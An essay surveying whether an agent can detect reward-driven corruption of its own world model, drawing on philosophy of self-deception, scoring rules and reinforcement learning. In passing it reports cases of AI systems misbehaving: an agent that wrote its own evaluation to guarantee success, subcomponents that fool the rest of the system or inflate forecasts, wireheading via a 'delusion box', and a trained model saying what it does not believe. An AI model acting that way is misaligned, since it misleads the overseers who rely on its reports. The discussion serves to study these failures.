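# Can an Agent Detect Corruption of Its Own World Model from the Inside?

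## What a corrupted world model is and what counts as checking from the inside

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. It is corrupted when the agent holds some false beliefs because they are rewarding or comforting, and would not hold them on the evidence alone. Philosophers study a human form of this problem as self-deception, and a related problem arises in artificial systems that learn from reward.

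Suppose an agent picks projects, and its evidence about a certain kind of project supports a 0.30 chance of success, but it believes the chance is 0.76. A modest pull from reward is enough to produce that shift. Suppose also that the evidence is a fair guide to the world, so about thirty in a hundred such projects succeed, and that each project costs 50 and returns 100 if it works. The expected loss is then 20 per project, but the agent expects a gain of 26. If it funds a hundred of them, it will expect to finish 2,600 ahead but will actually finish about 2,000 behind.

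The error's direction makes it worse than its size alone would suggest. An error that reward steers does not cancel out over many estimates, as errors scattered evenly around the truth tend to. It also affects what the agent does, because the agent funds the projects it overrates. And the pressure that raised the estimate may act again when the agent reviews it, which is why detection is hard even for a careful agent.

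### Agents, world models and credences

Zhu (2026) describes the usual machine learning setup in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. An agent receives observations, which may show only part of the state of its surroundings, and takes actions that change that state. Its policy is the rule that determines the next action from the history of observations and actions. Reward is a number that measures progress toward the task's goal, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. True beliefs matter to this objective only insofar as they help the agent earn reward.

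"World model" is a looser term. Zhu notes that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of the environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as any approximation of how the environment's state changes in response to the agent's actions. Such a model can be implicit in the agent's behavior. The agent that picks projects may have no component that stores the number 0.76, which may exist only in the pattern of what the agent funds and at what price.

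*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes in a world model both how hidden states change and how they produce observations, because the true state of the world is mostly hidden. An error in the model can therefore distort how the agent interprets evidence as well as what it predicts. If, according to the agent's model, good projects usually look bad in their first year, a bad first year will not move the agent's estimate from 0.76.

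*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a behavioural test from earlier work by Ward and colleagues to decide whether an artificial system believes something. Under this test, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false. The test can be applied without settling whether the system has a mind. It also extends to credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. For example, if only money matters to an agent and its credence that a project will succeed is 0.76, it will pay up to 76 for a project that returns 100 on success, and will refuse at 77.

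Credences are coherent when they agree with one another under the laws of probability. An agent that gives success 0.76 has to give failure 0.24. Calibration, by contrast, is a relation between credences and frequencies: of the events that a calibrated agent gives 30 percent, 30 percent occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* expresses it as a curve,

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y,

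where x is a person's credence in the proposition q and y is the objective probability of q, given that the person has that credence. Perfect calibration is the line y = x. For the project agent, y is 0.30 where x is 0.76. Its credences of 0.76 and 0.24 still add up to one, so the agent is perfectly coherent on this point and badly calibrated at the same time.

A misspecified model assigns no probability to the way the world actually works. If the agent had considered only success rates between 0.60 and 0.90, no number of failures could have brought its estimate down to 0.30. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats misspecification as normal, because an agent smaller than its environment cannot hold an exact model of it. The agent's probabilities may then be miscalibrated. Misspecification need not involve corruption,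 since an agent can leave out the truth for lack of memory or imagination. But reward may determine which possibilities the agent leaves out.

### Corruption, ignorance, noise and lying

An ignorant agent lacks the relevant evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes Sam, who mishears a weather forecast and tells Joan that the day will be sunny. Joan's belief is false, but her desires didn't cause it, and an accurate forecast would presumably correct it. The entry contrasts such innocent mistakes with the case of Allison, who believes, against most of her evidence, that her daughter has no learning difficulties. Allison has the information, but her wish or her anxiety distorts how she reads it.

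Noise has no preferred direction. If the true chance of success is 0.30, an agent that estimates it at 0.22 in the morning and 0.38 in the afternoon is unreliable but right on average. Noise can still look like corruption when the agent acts only on its highest estimates. If it funds only the ten proposals it rates highest, those ten will on average do worse than it estimated, because overestimated proposals are more likely to reach the top ten. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the effect with a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone and finds the team less able than expected from the general link between height and ability. A shortfall among the funded projects therefore does not establish corruption. It is better to compare estimates with outcomes for all the proposals the agent rated, including those it did not fund, because pure noise leaves the estimates right on average across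 the whole set.

A liar's world model may be accurate. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes Jeff, a political candidate who says his opponent's measures would harm public schools when they would probably help. Jeff may be misinformed, having trusted a credible-looking report from his campaign manager. He may be lying, knowing that the measures are good. Or he may be self-deceived, believing the charge because he wants something to attack. The voters hear the same speech in each case. The liar would act differently when he has nothing to gain from lying, because he still plans on the basis of the truth. By contrast, the businesswoman in Van Leeuwen's other main example believes that her failing firm will make profits, and she takes out a loan on that basis.

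Delusion and deception are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) calls the record of public and private bodies in delivering such projects dismal. Its title names two explanations, of which only delusion is a fault in the planner's world model.

Corruption in this sense does not require an intention to deceive oneself. Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception does. Those who think it does must explain how people can be fooled by a trick they know they are playing on themselves, and many answer by dividing the mind into a part that deceives and a part that believes. Their opponents hold that a desire or an anxiety is enough to bias how someone handles evidence, without any intention to deceive. This second view applies more easily to artificial agents, whose bias may come from training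 rather than from any aim of their own. A few human cases fit neither view well. For example, a jealous lover who believes without evidence in an infidelity he dreads has a motive for his error, but the belief brings him little comfort.

Van Leeuwen sorts theories of self-deception partly by what they say the self-deceived person retains of the truth. On some theories, the businesswoman still believes, in an unconscious or walled-off part of her mind, that her firm will fail. According to the philosopher Alfred Mele, she has no such belief, only data that favour it. For the project agent, the question is whether 0.30 survives somewhere as an estimate or only the files that would support it survive. This matters for detection because an agent might find a stored estimate by looking inward, but if only the files remain, it has to weigh the evidence again with the faculty that weighed it badly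 before.

### Three strengths of "inside"

An inside check uses only the agent's own beliefs, memory and reasoning, and observations as the agent interprets them. These checks vary considerably in strength, depending on what the agent has available.

The weakest check is reflection alone, in which the agent reviews its existing beliefs and asks itself whether its estimate is sound. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) illustrates this with Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves incorrectly, and fools at random. Raymond asks a man whether he is a knight. The man says yes and Raymond believes him, even though a knave would also have said yes.

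Reflection becomes stronger when the agent can also make new observations, but it still has to interpret them. Barnett gives the example of Roxanne, whose only information about the fuel in her car comes from the gauge. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the reading, and notes that the gauge was correct. After ten days she concludes that it has been right every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who similarly counts his diagnoses as correct when he is confident of them. *Forage V2* (2026) reports a similar case in which an AI agent wrote its own evaluation and so guaranteed its own success.

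The danger is greater for a corrupted agent than for Roxanne, because its interpretation of the evidence may also be biased. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains what Mele calls positive misinterpretation: a person who wants something to be true misreads data as supporting it when he would otherwise easily recognize that they count against it. The project agent might take a missed deadline as a sign of high standards. New observations are still worth having, because some are hard to explain away. If Roxanne's car stopped on the road, for example, the dead engine would be hard to reconcile with a full tank.

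Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that nobody should trust a source of unknown reliability on any subject, including its own reliability. He thinks this general rule explains what is wrong with both procedures, and that asking a source to vouch for itself raises no special problem. His opponents would let Roxanne trust the gauge about the fuel and object only when she uses its readings to judge the gauge itself. If Barnett is right, a serious doubt about an agent's world model extends to every forecast that rests on it, and the agent cannot set the doubt aside for everyday purposes while it investigates.

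The strongest inside check adds access to the agent's own internal states, so that it can examine how it reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Pilots short of oxygen offer a human parallel. The US Federal Aviation Administration's brochure *Hypoxia* (2024) explains that lack of oxygen affects the brain first and usually appears as a loss of judgment. In altitude chambers, some people can no longer sort a deck of cards by suit but think they are doing fine, so reflection doesn't help them. The body still gives subtle clues, such as tingling or a headache, and pilots can learn in training to recognize their own. Oxygen loss is an impairment rather than corruption, since no reward steers it, but it also damages the faculty that should detect the problem.

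A system can have an internal state without having access to it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a paper on agents that believe something while judging the belief unjustified, distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to keep or drop conclusions, and the information available to it when it assesses itself. For example, an outside examiner might recover the figure 0.30 from the project agent's internals even though the agent could not access it when assessing itself.

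### Independence, not location

An outside check relies on something that the corrupting pressure has not shaped, wherever that thing is located. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pilot at 10,500 feet works out that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she had planned on, then remembers that the altitude may have impaired her reasoning. A colleague on the ground who reached the same result from the same instrument readings would not have this worry. An oximeter clipped to the pilot's own finger would also be an outside check, because its reading of her blood oxygen does not depend on how well she is thinking. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, suggests a dipstick for Roxanne, which she can use without leaving the car behind.

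Conversely, a consultant whose fee depends on the project going ahead is under the same pressure, even though she works in another building. A second AI system that learned from the same rewards may have the same problem. Independence is also a matter of degree. The pilot still has to read the oximeter and act on the figure, although a number leaves her less room for interpretation than a feeling of being alert.

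The same criterion applies when one part of an agent checks another. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical agent with an epistemic part, which forms beliefs and aims only at accuracy, and an instrumental part, which uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable than the epistemic part, it may try to fool the weaker part. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges that real agents do not divide so neatly, but the example shows that an internal checker's value depends on whether the same pressure has reached it. A checker that reward has not shaped provides an outside check, even though it is part of the agent. If the training that inflated the project agent's estimates also adjusted the component that reviews them, agreement between the two is very weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

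### Noticing an error and repairing it

An agent may be able to tell that something is wrong without being able to tell what. The project agent notices the corruption when it stops trusting its estimate of 0.76, and repairs it when it gets back to 0.30. If it knew that its errors lean toward reward, it would know to lower the estimate, but not by how much. With a cost of 50 and a return of 100, the agent breaks even at 0.50, so if it lowers its estimate only to 0.55, it still funds every losing project.

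Sometimes an agent learns that its reasoning may be faulty but not which way to correct its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anton, who reasons well, and Ana, who reasons badly, drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right only 60 percent of the time. Each has reason to be less confident, but Ana cannot tell from this whether she should now put 60 percent confidence in her own conclusion or in Anton's.

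Agolli similarly argues that when an agent's self-assessment conflicts with its conclusion, the conflict shows that one of them is mistaken but not which one. In one example, an agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly counts against the conclusion. In another, an agent finds a real security flaw by sound reasoning, but its self-assessment counts against the finding because a usually reliable critic has issued a misleading warning. The conflict looks the same in both agents, although only the first should drop its conclusion.

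A self-assessment that is usually right can still be wrong in most of the cases where the agent disagrees with it. In an example with invented numbers, Agolli supposes a thousand conclusions that have drawn a warning, of which the self-assessment judges 920 correctly. The agent keeps 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, because the agent responds to a signal that the self-assessment cannot use, and 57 of those 101 rest on sound reasoning. A corrupted agent could use the same argument as an excuse for ignoring its self-assessment, so the argument helps only an agent whose resistance has proved reliable by some independent measure.

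Agolli therefore distinguishes three capacities: detecting a difficulty, investigating it, and revising a belief based on the findings. Detection has some value even when the agent can't investigate or revise. An agent that knows only that 0.76 is suspect can postpone an irreversible decision and ask for an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer.

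## How reward and comfort get into an agent's beliefs

The project agent's estimate could have moved from 0.30 to 0.76 in several ways. The agent might enjoy expecting success, plan by assuming it will succeed, choose plans that its model happens to overrate, or tamper with its own inputs. One part of the agent might also work against another. The cause affects whether the original estimate of 0.30 remains anywhere in the agent.

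### Beliefs chosen partly for how they feel

In standard economic models, beliefs matter only for making decisions, so accurate beliefs are always best. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, add that people also enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. An optimist is happier while she waits, but she also acts on her optimism and gets worse results. In their model, a person's beliefs are the ones that maximize her average well-being over her lifetime, counting both effects.

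This usually favors some optimism. A person with accurate beliefs is already making the best decision available, so changing it slightly does her almost no harm. While the bias is small, doubling it roughly doubles the pleasure and quadruples the harm, so the pleasure from a small enough bias outweighs the harm. Investors in the model may even buy an asset that loses money on average, if it offers a small chance of a very large gain.

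The project agent has a cruder choice, since it either funds a project or doesn't. Suppose it values money in proportion to the amount and gives anticipation and outcome equal weight. If it funds a project while certain of success, it looks forward to a gain of 50 and then loses 20 on average, which is better overall than funding nothing. Once it has decided to fund, more optimism increases its anticipation without increasing its expected loss, so its optimal credence in success is 1. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that other factors may keep beliefs close to reality, and suggest that a fuller model could penalize large distortions.

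Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, build in such a penalty. Let p(x) be the probability that an unbiased observer would give to an outcome x, q(x) the agent's credence in it, and u(x) how much the agent would like it. The agent chooses its credences to maximize

Σ q(x) u(x) − λ Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)].

The first sum is the utility the agent expects. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Caplin and Leahy, who write λ as 1/θ, use this penalty because it reflects how easily the agent could tell its chosen beliefs from the objective ones, so a belief that experience plainly contradicts incurs a large penalty.

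To find the best q, take the derivative with respect to each q(x) and set it to zero, with a constant μ to keep the credences adding up to one:

u(x) − λ(ln[q(x)/p(x)] + 1) − μ = 0.

So ln[q(x)/p(x)] equals u(x)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every outcome, and therefore

q(x) = p(x) exp(u(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(u(x)/λ) over all outcomes. This is a maximum because the divergence is convex in q. The formula tilts the original probabilities toward the outcomes the agent likes.

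With only two outcomes, success worth 1 and failure worth 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/λ). The project agent starts with a credence of 0.30 in success, which is odds of 0.43. At λ = 0.5 the multiplier is e², about 7.4, which raises the odds to 3.17 and the credence to 0.76.

| Price of distortion, λ | Odds multiplied by | Credence in success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
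| 1 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.96 |

Even at λ = 1, the agent's credence rises above its break-even point of 0.50, so it funds every losing project. At λ = 0.5, an honest credence of 0.30 scores 0.30 on the quantity the agent maximizes. A credence of 0.76 scores 0.54, while certainty scores 0.40 because the penalty cancels most of the extra pleasure.

The tilt has little effect on the probabilities of events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, and it leaves a probability of zero unchanged. At λ = 0.5, the distortion is greatest when the true chance is about 0.27, which is close to the chance the project agent faces. Caplin and Leahy use the same formula to explain procrastination. In their example, a person can do a chore now at a cost of 1, or wait. If she waits, she is equally likely to be free later, when the chore would cost 0.5, or busy, when it would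 cost 2. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so she should act now. With λ = 1, she believes she has an 82 percent chance of being free, so she expects waiting to cost 0.77 and delays.

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) describes a similar model in which a payoff affects beliefs as if it were evidence. For the project agent, wanting success has the same effect as a report that is 7.4 times as likely to appear before a success as before a failure. If the agent kept no record of where its confidence came from, it could not tell from its credence alone whether it had read such a report or only wanted success. A single parameter in Mayraz's model sets the strength and direction of the effect, and a negative value produces pessimism. Reversing the sign of λ in the example would lower the credence from 0.30 to 0.05.

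These models differ in what the agent knows about its own bias. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents are unaware that their beliefs may be biased and cannot work out the true probabilities from them. Caplin and Leahy's agent may know that an objective observer would say 0.30, but it treats this as one of several plausible opinions. In a second version of their model, the agent distorts its reading of each new signal and then combines the signal with its earlier beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that checked this calculation would find no mistake, because the bias is in its reading of the signal.

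### The same formula in reward training

Developers of language models often train them to produce text that earns a high reward, while penalizing them for drifting too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution to this problem is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where x is a piece of text, π₀(x) is the original model's probability of producing it, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the tilting formula with reward in place of utility. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof: the training objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from π*, so it is highest when the model matches π* exactly. Without the penalty, the ideal solution would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over.

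*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check that an answer is correct. Practical training methods only approximate this solution. The source of the reward still matters, because rewarding correct answers tilts the model toward the truth, while rewarding pleasing answers may tilt it away.

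In this case, the formula tilts the model's output. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 percent of the time when someone asks whether a project will succeed, and training gives "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the ideal trained model answers "yes" 76 percent of the time. It might still plan as if the chance were 30 percent, in which case it has learned to say something it does not believe. Or training might have changed the internal estimate that produces both its answers and its plans. The mathematics does not settle which of these happens, so experiments on language models are needed to find out.

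### Planning by assuming success

Some methods treat planning as inference. The agent assumes that things will go well and asks what it would probably have done in that case, instead of searching for the best action. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) gives each step a variable that marks it as "optimal", with a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. The agent then conditions on every step being optimal. This works well if each action has only one possible result, because the agent then only has to infer which actions to take.

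When chance plays a part, the agent also infers that it will be lucky. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 10 with a probability of one in a thousand loses 0.99 on average. Conditioning on optimality gives winning a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, and losing a weight of 0.999, so the agent behaves as if the ticket had a 96 percent chance of winning. This is the tilting formula again, with λ = 1, applied to the agent's beliefs about what its action will cause.

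The error shows up in how the agent values an action. In Levine's notation, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln E[exp(V(s′))],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V is its value, and E is the average over the real probabilities of each next state. One very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is very unlikely. The ticket comes out at +2.1 instead of −0.99. According to Levine, the agent in effect assumes that it has some control over chance, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same explanation.

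Levine's repair is to hold the probabilities of outcomes fixed and let the inference change only the agent's policy. He shows that this amounts to variational inference, in which one looks for the closest match to a target distribution within a restricted family. The family here contains only distributions in which the world behaves as it really does. The value of an action then becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)],

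and the ticket is worth −0.99 again. The method deliberately keeps some randomness in the agent's choices, so an agent that can either buy or walk away still buys 27 percent of the time, down from 89 percent. It now expects to lose when it does.

The repair works because someone can supply the untilted probabilities and keep the inference from changing them. A designer with a good model of the lottery can do this, but an agent whose only estimate is already 0.76 would hold the wrong number fixed.

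A related problem affects agents that learn by imitating past successes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. One of the gambles sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. If past players chose the three actions equally often, a third of the games that paid 1 came from that gamble. An agent that copies those games gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has, because the copied games leave out the gamble's losses. To fix this, Paster and colleagues group past games in a way that luck doesn't affect, then train the agent on each group's average result. In their tests, this raised the agent's average in this game from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.0.

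Learning from success is less dangerous if the agent keeps collecting new results. In the same game, one round of copying leaves the agent twice as likely to play safe as to gamble. If it kept playing and copying its new successes, the odds would become four to one, then eight to one. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that repeated updates of this kind reach an optimal policy in a broad class of problems. However, they can be slow. In an example from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and one round closes only 1 percent of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better option. These updates change how often the agent takes each action, but the world still determines how often each action works.

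### Planners that exploit errors in a model

Even if its model is unbiased, an agent that acts only on its highest estimates will, on average, get worse results than it expects, and the gap can be large. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose every proposal the project agent considers has a 0.30 chance of success, and its estimates scatter evenly around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of ten estimates will average about 0.45, the highest of a hundred 0.55, and the highest of a thousand 0.62. With a hundred proposals to choose from, the agent will typically find one that it expects to make a profit of 5 but that will lose 20 on average.

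A more thorough search makes the problem worse because it examines more options and so finds larger errors. If the agent also remembers only the plans it chose, its beliefs about the world will be biased toward reward, just as if someone had tampered with them. *Embedded Agency* discusses limiting the damage with quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of its options instead of taking the best one. In the example with a hundred proposals, the average estimate for the chosen one would fall to about 0.47, and the agent would usually decline to fund it. The method requires a trustworthy set of options to draw from, and its user has to decide how much risk to accept.

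In other systems the model learns from reward. Developers normally train a world model to predict accurately, but the most accurate model isn't always the one that helps the agent get the most reward. *Mismatched No More* (2021) therefore trains the model and the policy together on a single objective based on return. In a world with chance events, the best model for this objective is optimistic, giving each course of events a probability proportional to its true probability multiplied by its return. For a project that returns 100 on success and nothing on failure, such a model would predict success every time. *Mismatched No More* compensates by adjusting the reward as well, so that the two together never overestimate the policy's actual return. The model's predictions are unsafe only when used without this adjustment, as they are when an agent consults them to find out what is true.

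Designers sometimes make a model optimistic on purpose, to encourage exploration. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) modifies DreamerV3, a leading system that learns by imagining the results of its actions, so that its model favors imagined events that turn out better than expected. An agent that overrates an untried option will try it. If the option disappoints, the result is added to the model's training data, which can correct the optimism.

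An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records has no such correction. Developers often subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that the penalized estimate is a lower bound on real performance if the measure of uncertainty is at least as large as the model's actual error. A model that is confidently wrong would not meet this condition.

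The way developers organize training can also give an agent false beliefs, even when no one rewards optimism. *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that set and pursue their own targets. These agents can form false beliefs about certain targets and chase those targets blindly. In controlled environments, changes to the training helped the agents deal with these delusions themselves.

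### Control over the inputs

An agent can also get more reward by changing its sensor readings. Researchers call this wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward center of their brains. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study it with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box stands between the world and the agent, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They ask which of four idealized agents would use the box.

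The reinforcement learning agent would use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes and the box lets it set that reward to the maximum of 1. It does this once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.30, the threshold is 0.59. The goal-seeking agent, whose goal refers only to its observations, programs the box to show the goal achieved. The prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, programs the box to show a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing new about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

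Of the first three agents, only the reinforcement learning agent can change its reward and leave its other observations alone, so its world model may stay accurate. It knows that it has tampered with the signal and doesn't care. The other two have to replace the observations themselves, so they stop observing the world. None of the three needs a false belief to enter the box, and the goal-seeking agent could understand exactly what it is doing. But afterwards it has no new evidence to correct its errors about the world.

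Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent can avoid the box if its goals refer to the state of the world, as its model represents it, rather than to its observations. He compares this to his own reasons for avoiding methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would destroy his health and his relationships, which he cares about now. The project agent would likewise reject a box that displayed successful projects, because its model would predict that the real projects would fail. The agent therefore depends heavily on its model. Hibbard acknowledges that the model must be accurate, and adds that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. An agent that already believes the 0.76 figure would avoid the box but still fund the wrong projects.

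Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers value. On its own this doesn't help, since the agent could still tamper with the evidence, so they add a constraint. The agent keeps two probability distributions. One, B, predicts the reward it will observe in a given state. The other, C, says what reward it should expect there, given its beliefs about what is valuable. The agent may take an action only if

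B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

A chess-playing agent might get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and not yet know which positions are wins. If it jammed its sensor, it would be sure of observing a reward of 1, so B would be 1. But C would be about a third, because the agent has no reason to think the resulting position is a win. Since B and C differ, the constraint rules the action out. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this constraint chooses actions for their expected effect on the world and has no incentive to raise the reward signal for its own sake. The agent can still learn from reward. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should.

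This check works from the inside, without the agent recognizing tampering as such. But it compares two of the agent's own distributions, so it can miss an error that both share. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the reward signal is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, and they leave open how to robustly specify the agent's initial beliefs about value. Their constraint therefore protects against an agent that plans to deceive itself, but not against training that has already distorted the agent's expectations.

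### Parts that work against each other

Many of these repairs keep reward from influencing one part of the agent, usually its world model. This separation could fail if, as *Embedded Agency* describes, an instrumental part fools a weaker epistemic part. The survey concludes that a design should not depend on its parts being equally capable, since one of them may improve faster. It also warns that when work is divided up, a part given a task may find it easier to convince the rest of the system that the task is done than to do it. If the project agent had a component that earned credit whenever the agent's forecasts looked good, the component could earn that credit by improving the projects or by inflating the forecasts, and inflating the forecasts would often be less work.

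The writer Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes have suggested a mechanism that needs no such scheming, in which reward reinforces thoughts as well as actions. Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the brain as learning both a model of the world and how desirable each plan or thought is. A simple process adjusts the desirability of whatever the person is thinking about to better match the reward that arrives. The person then tends to think the thoughts that are most desirable. For example, when someone is short of salt, the idea of eating a salty cracker brings a reward before any cracker appears.

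In this account, the world model can learn from prediction alone and still give biased answers, because reward affects which parts of it the person consults. Byrnes also notes that the same plan may seem attractive when a person thinks about it one way and unattractive another way. If thinking about failure is unpleasant, the person will tend to think about the plan in the attractive way. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest a similar process for memory, in which people who remember good outcomes more easily come to think such outcomes are more likely.

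Selective memory can produce the same error as the tilting formula. Suppose the project agent has accurate records of a hundred past projects, of which thirty succeeded, and estimates the chance of success from the examples that come to mind. If each success comes to mind 7.4 times as readily as each failure, successes will make up 76 percent of the examples. The agent has not chosen a false belief, and it would find no error by checking its memories one at a time. But it could still recover the correct rate of 0.30 by counting all the records.

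Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about how the brain works, and Brunnermeier and Parker describe their own remarks on brain processes as speculative. Experiments would have to show whether people reason this way. The example does show that a corrupted estimate can come from accurate records. In that case, the agent could correct the estimate by changing how it searches its memory, without new evidence about the world.

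## Why an agent's own probabilities vouch for themselves

Whatever raised the project agent's estimate to 0.76, its simplest check is to ask itself whether the number is right. Several mathematical results explain why it will usually answer yes. An agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others it could switch to without new evidence, and expects its forecasts to match the frequencies in the long run. This is equally true of corrupted and accurate agents, so an agent's confidence in its own credences is very weak evidence that they are accurate.

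### Scoring one's own credences

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty, or loss, once the outcome is known. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of teaching notes, lists three common ones, including the squared error (Y − q)², where q is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with credence p in success that reports q expects a loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

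The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So the agent expects the lowest loss from reporting its actual credence. If it has credences in many propositions and its total loss is the sum of the losses on each, the same argument applies to every one of them.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every coherent agent expects a lower loss from its own credences than from any others. Philosophers call an agent immodest if it doesn't expect any other credences to be more accurate than its own. Under a strictly proper rule, then, every coherent agent is immodest, however it came by its credences. For the project agent, squared error gives these average losses:

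| | Reporting 0.76 | Reporting 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent expects | 0.182 | 0.394 |
| In fact | 0.422 | 0.210 |

The agent expects to lose 0.212 by switching from 0.76 to 0.30, but it would actually gain 0.212. The two amounts are equal because (q − p)² stays the same when q and p are swapped. An agent that believed 0.30 would therefore expect to lose the same amount by switching to 0.76, and neither agent could tell from this comparison which of them was right.

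David Lewis argued in 1971 that a method can be trusted only if it is immodest, meaning that it does not estimate any competitor to be more accurate than itself. If it did, anyone who trusted it should switch to the competitor. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, accept a version of this argument but deny that it obliges everyone to use a proper scoring rule. In their view, it only rules out combining credences with a way of valuing accuracy that makes the agent modest, and the agent can fix this by changing either one.

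An improper scoring rule would not help the project agent. Under absolute error, |Y − q|, the agent would expect a loss of 0.365 from reporting its own probability, 0.76, and only 0.240 from reporting 1. It would be modest, meaning that it would expect another probability to score better than its own, but adopting the one it expects to score best would move it to 1, even further from 0.30.

Immodesty also doesn't make an agent reject evidence. Suppose the project agent can run a pilot study, and expects the study to raise its credence to 0.95 with probability two thirds and lower it to 0.38 with probability one third. These average out to its current credence of 0.76, as coherence requires. The agent expects a loss of 0.110 if it forecasts after the study and 0.182 if it forecasts now, so it would welcome the study. But until it learns something new, it can't expect any other particular number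 to be a better forecast than 0.76.

The agent's credences are usually compared only with other credences about the same propositions. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) considers stronger principles that widen the range of alternatives. The wider range matters when an agent's model leaves out the truth, because its credences may be the best it can find for the possibilities it has considered, even though a model with more possibilities would do better.

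### Certainty about one's own calibration

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a related result, that a Bayesian forecaster is certain he will be well calibrated in the long run. Such a forecaster starts with coherent credences and updates them by conditioning on what he observes. Each day he gives a probability for the next day's weather, having seen how all his earlier forecasts turned out.

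The simplest case concerns medians. Each day, the forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. He does this knowing how all his earlier medians turned out, so by his own probabilities the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin. Before the first forecast, he would have given less than one chance in a billion to 80 or more of the first 100 maxima exceeding their medians. But even if that happens, he can't conclude that his next median is too low, because by definition he thinks the next maximum is equally likely to exceed it or not.

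The general theorem allows any selection of days, as long as the decision to include a day comes before its outcome is known. Let p_k be the proportion of selected days, up to day k, on which the forecast event happens, and let f_k be the average forecast for those days. If the selection never runs out, the forecaster gives probability 1 to

p_k − f_k → 0.

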